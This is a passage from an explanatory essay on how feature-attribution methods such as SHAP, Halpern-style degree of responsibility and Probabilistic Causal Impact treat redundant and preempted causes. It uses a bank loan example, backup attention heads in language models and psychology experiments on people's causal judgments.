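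Redundant faults are relevant by this definition, so each gets positive credit, but the corrected scores are still 1/2 each under both of the bank's rules. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) prove a result in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that explains why. The Shapley values stay the same if a coalition instead gets the value 1 when changing its features could alter the prediction. Under the OR rule, either fault guarantees refusal, but approval requires changing both. Under the AND rule, only both faults together guarantee refusal, and changing either is enough for approval. Switching between the two ways of valuing a coalition therefore turns one rule's coalition values into the other's, so the scores are the same under both rules.

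The correction can still change rankings a great deal. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, using the same samples for both. They measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top three features. Across 11 datasets, average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They reported essentially no correlation between the tools, which fits most of the larger datasets better than the small ones. The results don't show how much of the disagreement came from redundant features.

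### The costs of dropping the total

Without a fixed total, scores are harder to compare across cases. Debt gets a degree of responsibility of 1 whether it is an applicant's only fault or one of five faults that are all necessary for the refusal. You cannot say what percentage of a decision was due to debt, or add up its scores across applicants to find how much of the bank's refusal rate it explains. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 would restore the percentages, but the AND rule's scores of 1 and 1 would become 1/2 and 1/2, the same as under the OR rule.

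Duplicate columns are also a problem for scores that do not divide a fixed total. Suppose again that either of two debt columns is enough to count as high debt. Under the OR rule, the history's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the AND rule, the history's degree remains 1, but each debt column gets only 1/2, although high debt is necessary for the refusal.

A more serious problem is that the smallest contingency may be far-fetched. Bertossi and colleagues describe a version of Alice who is 30 and would still be refused a loan if she had made no recent credit inquiries. If she were 35, having no inquiries would get her the loan, so her inquiries get some responsibility. But she can't change her age. RESP's averaging gives little weight to unusual values of the feature it is scoring, but it doesn't do the same for unusual contingencies. Because the method takes the highest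 score, it uses a far-fetched contingency instead of an ordinary one of the same size if the far-fetched one gives the feature a greater effect.

The obvious remedy is to exclude unreasonable changes, but someone has to decide which ones are unreasonable. That choice can change the score even in the simple story of Suzy and Billy. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the shattering depends on it once you suppose that Billy did not throw. But if you may instead hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, you need no other changes and her degree is 1. That test requires imagining that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses, which contradicts the assumption that his aim is perfect. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) therefore makes her degree depend on which settings the model allows.

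For classifiers, Bertossi's 2020 survey proposes constraints that give impossible combinations a probability of zero, such as an applicant aged 20 or under with an overdraft of more than $50 million. In a tutorial, *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Bertossi notes that there has been little research on using such knowledge in attribution scores.

Allowing only combinations that occur in the data is too strict. Bertossi and colleagues consider 10,000 records with 30 features, each with ten possible values. For a case drawn at random from all possible combinations, the chance that any feature gets a positive score with a contingency of eight or fewer changes is below 1 in 1,000. Real applicants resemble each other more than random combinations do, so the chance would be higher in practice, but many applicants would still have no close match in the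 bank's files.

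## Preemption: when only one of two sufficient factors did the work

You can calculate nearly every score in the last five sections from a model's outputs for various inputs. But the staged review showed that these outputs aren't enough when a bank stops at the first fault it finds.

### Alice and Bob

The bank in Urbaniak and colleagues' example rejects all women and checks credit only for men, so it refused Alice without checking her credit, which was bad. Bob also has bad credit, and the bank refused him after checking it.

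With good credit, Bob would have got the loan, so his credit is a but-for cause of the refusal. His gender is not, because the bank would also have refused him if he had been a woman.

Alice's gender alone caused her to be denied the loan, yet neither her gender nor her bad credit passes the but-for test. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had had good credit, she would still have been rejected for being a woman. She would have gotten the loan only if both had been different.

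Halpern's definition gives this answer by using a witness, as it did for the bottle. Suppose the model of the bank has a variable for whether the applicant failed a credit check. Alice did not fail one, because the bank never ran it. If you hold that fact fixed and change her gender, the bank lends to her, so her gender is a cause. Her credit is not a cause, because changing it never gets her the loan, whatever else you hold at its actual value. To test her gender this way, you have to imagine a man with bad credit who somehow doesn't fail the check. He would be a strange applicant, but imagining him is a way to test whether the route through the credit check was active.

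### Two procedures, one function

Compare three ways a bank could handle faults A and B:

1. Refuse if the applicant has A. Otherwise, refuse if the applicant has B.
2. Refuse if the applicant has B. Otherwise, refuse if the applicant has A.
3. Look at both, and refuse if the applicant has either.

All three procedures approve people with neither fault and refuse everyone else. Because they compute the same function, a method that uses only inputs and outputs must return the same scores for each. But when an applicant has both faults, A causes the refusal under the first procedure, B causes it under the second, and neither has priority under the third, so no single set of scores can be correct for all three. Changing the reference case or testing more inputs would not help, because the procedures give the same output for every input.

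Fractional inputs might seem to offer a way out. As the section on gradients showed, integrated gradients can give different credit in two models that agree about every real applicant. But consider these two formulas, where x1 is high debt and x2 is a short history:

- x1 + (1 − x1)·x2
- x2 + (1 − x2)·x1

In the first, high debt multiplies the history term by zero, so only debt contributes to the refusal. In the second, a short history multiplies the debt term by zero. Yet both expand to x1 + x2 − x1·x2, the smooth OR rule from earlier. They therefore agree for all inputs, including fractional ones, and integrated gradients gives each fault 1/2 in both.

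A log of the checks the software ran would show which procedure it followed. Alice might also find a record outside the bank, since a lender that pulls someone's credit report usually leaves an inquiry on it.

### Is the blindness a flaw?

Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, require attributions to ignore how a network computes its outputs. Their axiom of *implementation invariance* states that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must have identical attributions. Every method that adds up gradients along a path satisfies this axiom, because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT violates it, because it replaces gradients with differences that do not combine through a network's layers as gradients do.

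They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, without reference to how the network works inside. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can end with different parameters but the same function. The explanation shouldn't depend on which run the developer kept. Without the axiom, a lender could also change the reasons it gives applicants by rewriting its code, even if all its decisions stayed the same.

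No method that obeys the axiom can get both Alice's bank and its mirror image right. How much this matters depends on whether the internal steps mean anything outside the model. Applicants have no reason to care which of the two formulas above a programmer typed, but it matters to Alice whether the bank opened her credit file. The axiom seems right for a single formula and wrong for a procedure whose steps are real events, like ordering a credit report.

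Giving up the implementation invariance axiom isn't enough to solve the problem, either. DeepLIFT's credit varies with the implementation, but not necessarily according to which route was active.

### A bank that sometimes checks women

Under the original policy, if half of applicants are women and half have bad credit, independently of gender, SHAP gives Alice's gender and credit 1/8 each. This is the earlier result for an OR rule with a fair-coin population. Urbaniak and colleagues also study a noisier bank. It checks the credit of 20 percent of women and 90 percent of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. Of those it does check, it lends to all men who pass, 90 percent of women who pass, 5 percent of men who fail and no women who fail. The chances of getting a loan are therefore:

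| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 0.18 |
| Man | 0.045 | 0.9 |

The average chance is 0.281. Alice's chance is 0, so there is 0.281 to divide between her two features:

- If you add her gender first, the chance falls to 0.09, a drop of 0.191. Adding her credit removes the remaining 0.09.
- If you add her credit first, the chance falls to 0.0225, a drop of 0.259. Adding her gender removes the remaining 0.0225.

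Averaging the two orders gives 0.174 to her credit and 0.107 to her gender. SHAP now ranks her credit above her gender, even though the bank probably never looked at her credit because her gender had already settled the decision.

Urbaniak and colleagues argue that SHAP's averaging inflates the score for credit because bad credit is correlated with failing a check. This can't be right as it stands. Gender and credit are independent in their model, and whether the applicant failed a check is not one of the two features in the calculation. Marginal and conditional Shapley values are therefore identical here, and causal ones are the same too, because neither feature influences the other.

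The ranking depends on how a woman with good credit, whose chance is 0.18, compares with a man with bad credit, whose chance is 0.045. The two Shapley values differ by exactly half of that gap. Credit ranks higher because bad credit is harder to overcome at this bank than being a woman. If the bank lent to 25 percent of the men who failed the check instead of 5 percent, gender would get 0.174 and credit 0.152, even though the policy for women and the link between bad credit and failed checks would be unchanged.

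They also object that SHAP gives gender a score of the same size, 0.107, for Alice and Bob. But their comparison ignores signs. Bob's score is −0.107, and the minus sign is useful because it shows that being a man improved his chances.

### Probability of necessity and sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three measures that apply the but-for test to uncertain outcomes:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur.
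- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

This bank never lends to a woman with bad credit. For Alice, the third measure is therefore the chance that changing one feature would get her the loan, which is 0.180 for credit and 0.045 for gender. The SHAP ranking depended on the same two numbers, so credit ranks first again.

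But these figures describe women with bad credit in general, and the bank checked a fifth of them. Suppose we learn from the bank's log that it did not check Alice. Good credit would not have led to a check, so the probability of necessity for her credit is 0. For her gender, assume that the bank would check as a man anyone it would check as a woman. Then it would have checked seven-eighths of the unchecked women if they had been men. A man with Alice's credit would have failed the check and had a 5 percent chance of getting the loan anyway, so the probability of necessity for her gender is about 0.044.

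One log entry is enough to rank the two features correctly. Gender still gets a very low score, because a man with bad credit would nearly always have failed too. If you also hold fixed that Alice did not fail a check, gender's score rises to 0.875 and credit's stays at 0.

### Probabilistic Causal Impact

Urbaniak and colleagues' own method, *Probabilistic Causal Impact* (PCI), combines these probabilities with witnesses. Halpern's definition searches for a single witness that reveals a dependence. PCI draws tests at random and averages their results, as follows:

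1. Draw the chance events, such as whether the bank would check this applicant as a woman and as a man.
2. Choose which features to change: gender, credit or both, each with probability 1/3.
3. Flip a coin to decide whether to hold "failed a check" at its actual value.
4. Run the model twice with the same chance events, once with the applicant's actual features and once with the chosen features changed.
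5. Count a success if the first run ends in a refusal and the second in a loan.

A feature's score is the proportion of all draws that both change that feature and succeed. For Alice, the chances of success are:

| Features changed | "Failed a check" can change | "Failed a check" is held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 0.045 | 0.71 |
| Credit only | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.71 |

With each cell weighted by 1/6, the cells in which gender changes add up to 0.394, and those in which credit changes add up to 0.298. The published scores, 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit, are lower because the worked example twice applies the 2/3 chance of selecting each feature, which the paper's own definition does not do. Gender ranks above credit either way.

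Gender comes out ahead of credit because of the top right cell. In 70 percent of draws, the bank would have checked Alice as a man but not as a woman. If we hold fixed that she fails no check, making her a man gets her the loan, but changing only her credit never does.

The result depends on how often the analyst chooses to hold the witness fixed. If the witness is never held fixed, credit leads gender by 0.240 to 0.210 in the published figures. Gender overtakes credit only when the witness is held fixed in more than about 16 percent of draws.

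Credit's score is also hard to interpret. About nine-tenths of it comes from the bottom row, where gender changes too, so credit gets points for loans that Alice would receive as a man with good credit. Urbaniak and colleagues argue that a preempted cause should keep some score to reflect the chance that the preemption failed, which here means that the bank checked Alice after all. But with the same settings, gender scores 1/2 and credit 1/3 at the original bank, which never checks women, so the 1/3 cannot reflect a chance of a check.

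The same thing happens with Bob. His gender gets a small positive score, which Urbaniak and colleagues count as a success because being a man got him as far as a credit check. But the whole score comes from draws that turn him into a woman with good credit, and changing only his gender never gets him a loan.

They acknowledge a similar residue in another example, where one enemy poisons a desert traveler's water and another empties the canteen. In one version, the traveler dies of thirst and the poison could not have killed him, but the poisoner still gets 1/8, which they say "records no responsibility for the death".

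Their framework allows the simple remedy of changing one feature at a time. Averaging only the first two rows gives Alice's gender 0.38 and her credit 0.09 at the noisy bank. At the original bank, her gender gets 1/2 and her credit 0.

| Published scores at the noisy bank | Alice: gender | Alice: credit | Bob: gender | Bob: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 | −0.107 | 0.343 |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | 0.045 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.860 |
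| PCI without a witness | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.228 |
| PCI with a witness | 0.263 | 0.199 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

PCI with a witness is the only method in the table that meets all seven requirements Urbaniak and colleagues set for this example. They chose the requirements themselves, drawing on the philosophical literature, and did not ask other people to rate the causes. At least one requirement, that Bob's gender must get a positive score, is debatable.

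PCI also needs a complete causal model, including the chance that the bank would have checked a given woman if she had been a man. A lender that wrote its own procedure has most of this information, but an applicant or outside auditor usually doesn't. But PCI can handle larger problems than an exhaustive search for witnesses. In a scaled-up version of the rock-throwing story, the exhaustive search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while PCI still identified causes correctly more than 85 percent of the time with about 60 variables.

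### Giving Shapley values the same information

PCI uses a variable that the SHAP analysis didn't include, so Urbaniak and colleagues added "failed a check" as a third feature and computed Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values. For Alice, the values are 0.176 for credit, 0.097 for gender and 0.007 for the failed check, so credit still has the largest value.

The values for Bob are undefined because the calculation sets "failed a check" to yes and then averages over good and bad credit. That average requires an outcome for someone with good credit who failed a check, a combination that is impossible under the model.

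You can avoid this problem by adding a feature for whether the bank ran a check, instead of one for whether the applicant failed it. If the bank did not check Alice, the missing check gets 0.11, credit gets 0.10 and gender gets 0.07. Credit still ranks above gender because some of the orders add credit before any feature that shows the bank didn't look at it.

A better fix is to use only the order in which the bank consulted its information: gender, then whether to run a check, then credit. Gender now gets 0.19, the missing check gets 0.09 and credit gets 0. This is an asymmetric Shapley value, except that the order comes from the bank's procedure, not from causes in the world.

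Whenever a procedure stops early, this order gives exactly 0 credit to the features it didn't read. Nothing in the rest of the file can change the output after the procedure stops. In the staged review, with a faultless person as the baseline, debt gets a credit of 1 and history gets 0.

But the fix suits only procedures that stop early. Under an AND rule, the bank has to read both faults and each is necessary for the refusal, yet the fix would give all the credit to the one the bank reads second.

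### Can a model that reads everything at once contain preemption?

A *decision tree* applies a series of tests, and each result determines the next test or the verdict. Like the staged review, it can reach a verdict without using every feature. Training usually determines the order of the tests. A standard algorithm starts with whichever test best separates refusals from approvals.

Under the OR rule, testing the 100 applicants from the first section for bad history first identifies 50 people whom the bank refuses and leaves 50, of whom it approves 30. Testing for high debt first identifies only 40 refusals and leaves 60 people, split evenly between refusal and approval. The tree therefore starts with history, and it refuses an applicant with both faults without testing debt. If high debt had been the more common fault, the tree would have tested debt first.

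So the tree contains preemption, but which fault preempts the other depends on how common each was among other people. This seems a weak reason to tell an applicant that debt had nothing to do with the refusal. For speed, software can also evaluate all of a tree's comparisons at once, so that none is skipped. And many credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. A feature that one tree skips may count in another, and no tree stops another from running.

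Preemption does not occur in a points score. Each fault subtracts its points whether or not the other is present, so neither prevents the other from taking effect. If either subtraction alone would have been enough for refusal, the verdict is symmetrically overdetermined.

A neural network also takes in all its inputs at once, but it processes them in layers, and one internal component can suppress another. The formula x1 + (1 − x1)·x2 is a small example. It takes both faults as inputs, but high debt (x1 = 1) sets the second term to 0, which blocks the effect of the short history (x2 = 1). If you hold that term at its actual value of 0 and remove the debt, the output falls to 0, so debt is a cause by Halpern's definition and history is not. Preemption can therefore occur even when a model takes in every input at once, if one factor blocks an intermediate step that would have carried the other's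 effect.

You have to intervene inside the model to find such steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a network that makes two internal copies of its input and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. The inputs and outputs are equally consistent with the network using the first copy, the second or both. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two single-copy explanations are equally small. Setting one copy at a time shows which explanation is correct.

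### Backups inside language models

Researchers who disable parts of a language model sometimes find that other parts take over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was disabled in models recalling facts, another increased its effect to compensate. The paper raises the question of whether to attribute the output to the layer that was active in the intact network or to the parts that compensated. Mueller classifies these cases as preemption, which would make the originally active layer the cause, as Suzy's throw is.

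The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model has to supply the name "Mary". Three attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another, contribute most to this answer, and eight others serve as backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. Disabling the three main heads lowered this preference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Disabling the main heads and the backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

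Mueller expected that disabling components one at a time would find the main component and miss only the backup. The small drop of 0.28 suggests that such tests can badly underrate the main components too.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely idle backup can look the same as an irrelevant component if you examine components one at a time in the intact network. They therefore disable the main heads first, as Mueller suggested, and measure how much more each remaining head then matters. This method ranked a true backup above another head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact network, but it requires the main heads to be identified first.

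In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) applied witnesses to the same heads. Without witnesses, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. With witnesses, which held other components at their original values so that they could not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, the same kind of reversal as in Alice's case.

However, a truly idle backup would score 0 without witnesses, because removing it from the intact network would change nothing. The score of 0.74 suggests that these heads were already contributing, so they are not much like Billy's rock. Witnesses also did not help consistently in wider tests. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed worsened all three of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measures on GPT-2 and a Llama model. On Qwen3, it improved one measure and worsened the other two.

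*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a rival explanation for part of this behavior, in which some heads work against the main ones even in the intact network. Disabling the main heads also weakens this opposition, so the output falls less than expected even though no backup has switched on. In the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern opposed the main heads in this way. If this explanation is correct, some apparent preemption is really two opposing effects that shrink together.

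Not every component has a backup, and the backups that exist are often incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation across the full range of training text, but described it as imperfect and noisy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits four models used to process whether something is animate. It found no strong, compact backup in any of the models, although it could not rule out a more diffuse one.

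There is also early evidence of the strict, simultaneous redundancy that Mueller said no one had yet shown in large language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons to see whether different subsets could account for the same answer. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

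## How people judge redundant causes

Philosophers have supplied most of the verdicts on redundant causes so far, and they disagree about symmetric overdetermination. Psychologists have shown similar cases to ordinary people and asked them to rate each cause. Nearly all participants agreed about preemption. They usually held overdetermining causes responsible, but disagreed about how responsible each one was.

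### Two balls and a gate

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, showed 41 people 32 short animations of colliding billiard balls. In each clip, a ball called E either went through a small gate or missed it, and two other balls, A and B, were possible causes. After watching a clip three times, participants rated how responsible A and B were for what happened to E. They rated each ball on a separate slider from "not at all" (0) to "very much" (100), so they could give both balls 100 or both 0.

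Three of the clips match cases from earlier sections. In each, E starts at rest in front of the gate:

- **Joint causation.** A and B hit E at the same moment and it rolls through. Neither ball could have sent it through alone, as under an AND rule.
- **Overdetermination.** A and B again hit E together, but either alone would have been enough, as under an OR rule.
- **Preemption.** A knocks E through the gate just before B arrives to do the same.

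The average ratings were 76 and 75 for joint causation, 76 and 76 for overdetermination, and 92 and 4 for preemption. If people judged causes by the but-for test alone, they would have rated the overdetermining balls far lower than the jointly necessary ones. The ratings add up to about 150 in each of the first two clips and 96 in the third, so people weren't dividing a fixed total between the balls.

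However, the averages of 76 hide a disagreement. In both of these clips, most participants gave each ball either about 50 or about 100, and an even split between those answers would average about 75. Those who chose 50 may have been dividing responsibility equally, although they could also have meant that each ball was only somewhat responsible. In the preemption clip, almost everyone gave A close to the maximum and B zero.

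People also gave similar ratings to balls that were sufficient to keep E out of the gate and balls that were only necessary. In two clips, either ball alone would have made E miss, and the four ratings average 61. In two others, both balls were needed to make E miss, and the ratings average 57.

Redundancy did not lower ratings in the billiard clips, but it did in an earlier experiment by Chang (2009), described by Gerstenberg and colleagues. In that experiment, a toy train knocks down a house of cards, and in some versions a second train is approaching from the other side. Participants rated an agent's action significantly higher when the house would otherwise have stayed up.

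The wording of the question can also matter. Participants in Mandel (2003) focused on events that were necessary for an outcome when asked what would have had to be different to undo it, and on events that were sufficient in the circumstances when asked about its causes. But Gerstenberg and colleagues repeated their experiment with "caused" in place of "responsible" and got very similar ratings.

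### The counterfactual simulation model

To explain their ratings, Gerstenberg and colleagues propose that people imagine how a scene would have unfolded if something in it had been different. Their *counterfactual simulation model* does this with a physics program, adding random noise because people can't be sure where a ball would have gone. It combines up to four tests of a ball:

- **Whether.** Remove the ball. Would the outcome have changed? This is the but-for test, expressed as a probability.
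- **How.** Move the ball's starting position very slightly. Would E have gone through at a slightly different place or time? This resembles Lewis's idea of influence.
- **Sufficient.** Take the other ball away first. Would removing this one then have changed the outcome?
- **Robust.** Move the other ball's starting position slightly. Would removing this ball still have changed the outcome?

Before applying these tests, the model checks whether removing the ball would have changed anything about E's path, including its exact timing. A preempted ball fails this check, so it scores 0 on every test.

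Predictions from the whether test alone correlated with the average ratings at 0.61. Adding the how test raised the correlation to 0.82, and adding the sufficient test raised it to 0.87. The comparison did not include a version with the robust test, because in these clips its results were almost the same as those of the whether test.

With three tests, the predicted rating of a ball that passes the initial check is

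11.04 + 28.96 × whether + 25.32 × how + 31.97 × sufficient

An overdetermining ball scores about 0.01 on "whether", 1 on "how" and 0.99 on "sufficient". Its predicted rating is therefore about 68, the sum of the constant (11.0) and the contributions from "whether" (0.3), "how" (25.3) and "sufficient" (31.7). The preempted ball gets only the constant, about 11.

| Ball | Whether test only | Whether and how | Whether, how and sufficient | Average rating |
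|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causation, either ball | 69 | 72 or 73 | 66 | 76 or 75 |
| Overdetermination, either ball | 31 | 46 | 68 | 76 |
| Preemption, first ball | 40 | 53 | 75 | 92 |
| Preemption, backup | 30 | 11 | 11 | 4 |

The model predicts similar judgments for joint and overdetermining balls because it gives necessity and sufficiency similar weights, and each kind of ball meets only one of the two criteria. A joint ball is necessary for the outcome but not sufficient, while an overdetermining ball is sufficient but not necessary.

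Another clip helps to isolate the effect of sufficiency. Two balls altered E's path, but E was already heading for the gate and would have gone through without either ball. Participants rated the balls 44 and 46, about 31 points lower than the overdetermining balls. Like the overdetermining balls, these were unnecessary and affected how E went in, but here neither ball would have been needed even if the other had been absent. The difference in ratings is close to the weight on the sufficient test.

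The model does worst on preemption, the case people find easiest. It predicts a rating of 75 for the preempting ball because that ball fails the whether test, but people rated it 92. One possible explanation is that people forget the backup ball because it did nothing. The preempting ball would then pass all three tests, and the model would predict 97.

But people don't leave out every object that had no effect. In another experiment, 82 participants saw pairs of clips in which ball A hit ball B in exactly the same way and B went through the gate. In the first clip, a brick would have blocked B if A had not diverted it. In the second, the brick was elsewhere and B would have gone through anyway. Nothing touched the brick in either clip, yet participants said A caused B to go through the gate in the first clip but not in the second. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people may leave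 out idle objects only if those objects are rival causes, and accept that preemption remains unsolved.

They also tested a model with no counterfactuals, which used ten features of what actually happened, such as each ball's speed and whether it transferred force to E. Over all 32 clips, its correlation with the ratings was 0.77, lower than their own model's. But it came closer to the ratings than their own model did for the joint, overdetermining and preempting balls, so the evidence for counterfactual thinking comes mainly from other clips.

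The ratings also bear on Hall's distinction between production and dependence. In one clip, E rolls toward the gate, A is about to knock it off course, and B knocks A out of the way. B never touches E, just as Billy in Hall's story never touches the bomber he protects. B's average rating was 39, but one group of participants rated B near zero and another rated B highly. Across all the clips, roughly a third of participants gave most weight to how the outcome came about, while the rest cared more about necessity and sufficiency. People may disagree about some causes because they care about different relations, as Hall's view would suggest.

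The model is harder to apply to a bare refusal, which has no place or timing to vary. If the bank applies its OR rule in one step, removing either fault changes nothing, so both faults fail the initial check and the model predicts a rating of 11 for each. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the check gives the wrong result in cases of trumping, where a cause makes no difference even to the details. Without the check and the how test, the published weights would give about 43 to each fault under the OR rule and 40 under the AND rule. These figures are only extrapolations, because participants were rating moving balls.

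### More balls

Real scenes often have more than two possible causes. In *Causal judgments in complex situations*, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg made 20 clips, each with 2 to 12 balls. Ball B went through the gate in every clip. One group of 50 people judged whether B would have gone through without ball A. A second group of 50 judged whether A influenced how B went through, and a third judged whether A caused B to go through.

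The second group's answers had a correlation of 0.935 with the third group's causal judgments, compared with 0.81 for the first group's answers. Combining the two sets of answers raised the correlation only to 0.941. When Lu and colleagues fitted each of the 50 people in the third group separately, the how judgments alone fit best for 29 people, the whether judgments alone for 12, and both together for 9.

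People can judge how B went through by following the collisions from A to B, but to judge whether B would have gone through without A, they have to imagine a different chain of collisions, which gets much harder as balls are added. On a scale where 100 is completely certain, their certainty fell from 90 with two balls to 62 with twelve on the whether question, but only from 87 to 78 on the how question.

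In the most crowded scenes, people's answers to the whether question also moved away from what the simulations showed and closely matched the other group's answers to the how question. They seem to have assumed that any ball that took part was necessary. Anyone who reasons this way will tend to overlook redundancy, because a ball can take part even though another would have produced the same outcome without it. A credit model with hundreds of features is at least as complicated as a scene with twelve balls, and applicants can't watch its features interact as they could watch balls collide.

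### Teams that need everyone and teams that need anyone

Team games are closer to a lending decision in one respect, because a stated rule turns individual results into a win or loss. In an experiment reported in *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 people each played ten rounds with three computer players. Everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participant then saw how far off each player's count was and rated each player's responsibility for the team's result from 0 to 10.

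Each participant played under one of three rules:

- **Additive.** The team won if the four errors added up to no more than 6.
- **Everyone needed.** The team won if every player was within 2 of the right answer.
- **Anyone enough.** The team won if at least one player was exactly right.

If failures are treated like faults in a loan application, a loss follows an OR rule when the team needs all four players to succeed, because one failure is enough to lose. When the team needs only one player to succeed, all four must fail for it to lose, so the loss follows an AND rule.

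Suppose the team wins only if every player's answer is within the limit, and the players are off by 4, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last players are both over the limit, so correcting only one of their answers would not have saved the team. Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three predictions for rounds like this. If blame is proportional to error, the players get 4, 1, 2 and 3. The but-for test gives everyone 0. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, multiplied by 10 to fit the scale, gives 5, 0, 0 and 5.

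The degree of responsibility had the highest median correlation with participants' ratings (0.61), followed by the but-for test (0.46) and the size of the error (0.42). The degree of responsibility was the best of the three for 52 participants, and the size of the error was best for the other 17.

Still, participants paid some attention to the size of an error even when it made no difference to the result. When the team needed every player to succeed, a player who was off by 4 got more blame for a loss than one who was off by 3, though both had failed. Similarly, people might blame a debt ratio of 80 percent more than one of 55 percent, even if both exceed the bank's limit of 50 percent.

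When a result was overdetermined, each player's rating fell as more players shared responsibility for it. The degree of responsibility predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility equally. A later experiment by Lagnado and colleagues separates the two. The team won only if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did too. Participants blamed A less when only B succeeded than when only C succeeded. Three players failed in both cases, so equal division would give A the same blame. But in the first case, B's success made up for A's failure.

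The same experiment revealed a weakness in the degree of responsibility as a predictor of blame. When all four players failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B. But all four have the same degree, because it would take two other changes to make the result depend on any one of them.

To account for this, Lagnado and colleagues add a second quantity, *criticality*, to the degree of responsibility, which they call *pivotality*. Criticality is how important a player seems before anyone has played. They asked 40 people to rate player A's criticality in various teams, and a simple rule fitted the answers with a correlation of 0.97. Under this rule, a player whose success is essential has a criticality of 1, and players who can stand in for each other divide 1 equally.

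The same people then rated A's responsibility for wins and losses. Both quantities mattered:

| What stayed the same | What varied | A's average responsibility, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Two other changes needed before the result depended on A | 48 |
| | One other change needed | 58 |
| | No other change needed, in two situations | 82 and 90 |
| Pivotality of 1/3 | Lower, then higher criticality | 31, then 54 |
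| Pivotality of 1/2 | Lower, then higher criticality | 25, then 66 |

Pivotality alone correlated with the ratings at 0.77 and criticality alone at 0.67, while a weighted combination reached 0.90.

The two quantities can predict opposite judgments. Suppose all four players fail. If the team needed everyone to succeed, any one failure was enough for the loss, so A's pivotality is only 1/4. If the team needed just one success, every failure was necessary for the loss, so A's pivotality is 1. Participants still blamed A more in the first team, where A's failure was redundant, because that team had depended on A from the start.

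If people judged loan applications in the same way, they would assign more responsibility to a fault under the OR rule than under the AND rule. But criticality may not apply to loan applications as easily, because Lagnado and colleagues connect it with duties that people have before they act. A player whom the whole team depends on arguably has more of a duty to succeed. This reasoning doesn't extend to a fault such as a short credit history, though an applicant might feel that some faults were more avoidable than others.

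### Expected and unexpected causes

In the billiard experiment, balls A and B were equally likely to cause an outcome, prevent it or make no difference, so participants had no reason to find one more surprising than the other. In other settings, expectations have a large effect on what people judge to be the cause. After a forest fire, for example, they tend to name the lightning and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both.

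This preference reverses when each factor is enough on its own to produce the outcome. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) found that people then favor the more normal factor (described in Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, *Plural causes*). Here "normal" covers both what people expected and what moral or conventional rules allow.

Two models account for the reversal. Both assume that people imagine many alternative versions of events, in which common factors are present more often than rare ones. Some factors keep their actual values, so these versions stay fairly close to what happened.

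In the *counterfactual effect-size model* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023), a factor's rating in simple situations is its correlation with the outcome across these imagined cases. Under an AND rule, the outcome mostly follows the rare factor, because the common one is usually already present. Under an OR rule, the outcome mostly follows the common factor, because the rare one is usually absent.

The *necessity-sufficiency model*, from Icard and colleagues, rates each factor by a weighted average of two scores. The necessity score measures whether removing the factor from the actual situation would prevent the outcome. The sufficiency score measures how likely the factor would be to bring about the outcome if it were added to a case with neither the factor nor the outcome. The average puts more weight on sufficiency if the factor is common and more on necessity if it is rare.

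The 100 loan applicants from earlier sections can illustrate both models. High debt is the rarer fault, at 40 percent, and a short history is the commoner one, at 50 percent. If people imagine cases in exactly these proportions, the ratings for an applicant with both faults are:

| Model | AND rule: debt | AND rule: history | OR rule: debt | OR rule: history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual effect size | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
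| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both models rank the rarer fault first under the AND rule and the more common one first under the OR rule. Keeping some factors at their actual values would change the ratings but not their order.

Konuk and colleagues cite ten later studies as evidence that the two models predict judgments well across various tasks. Most research on normality has used written stories, but Gerstenberg and colleagues mention early evidence that normality also affects judgments about billiard balls.

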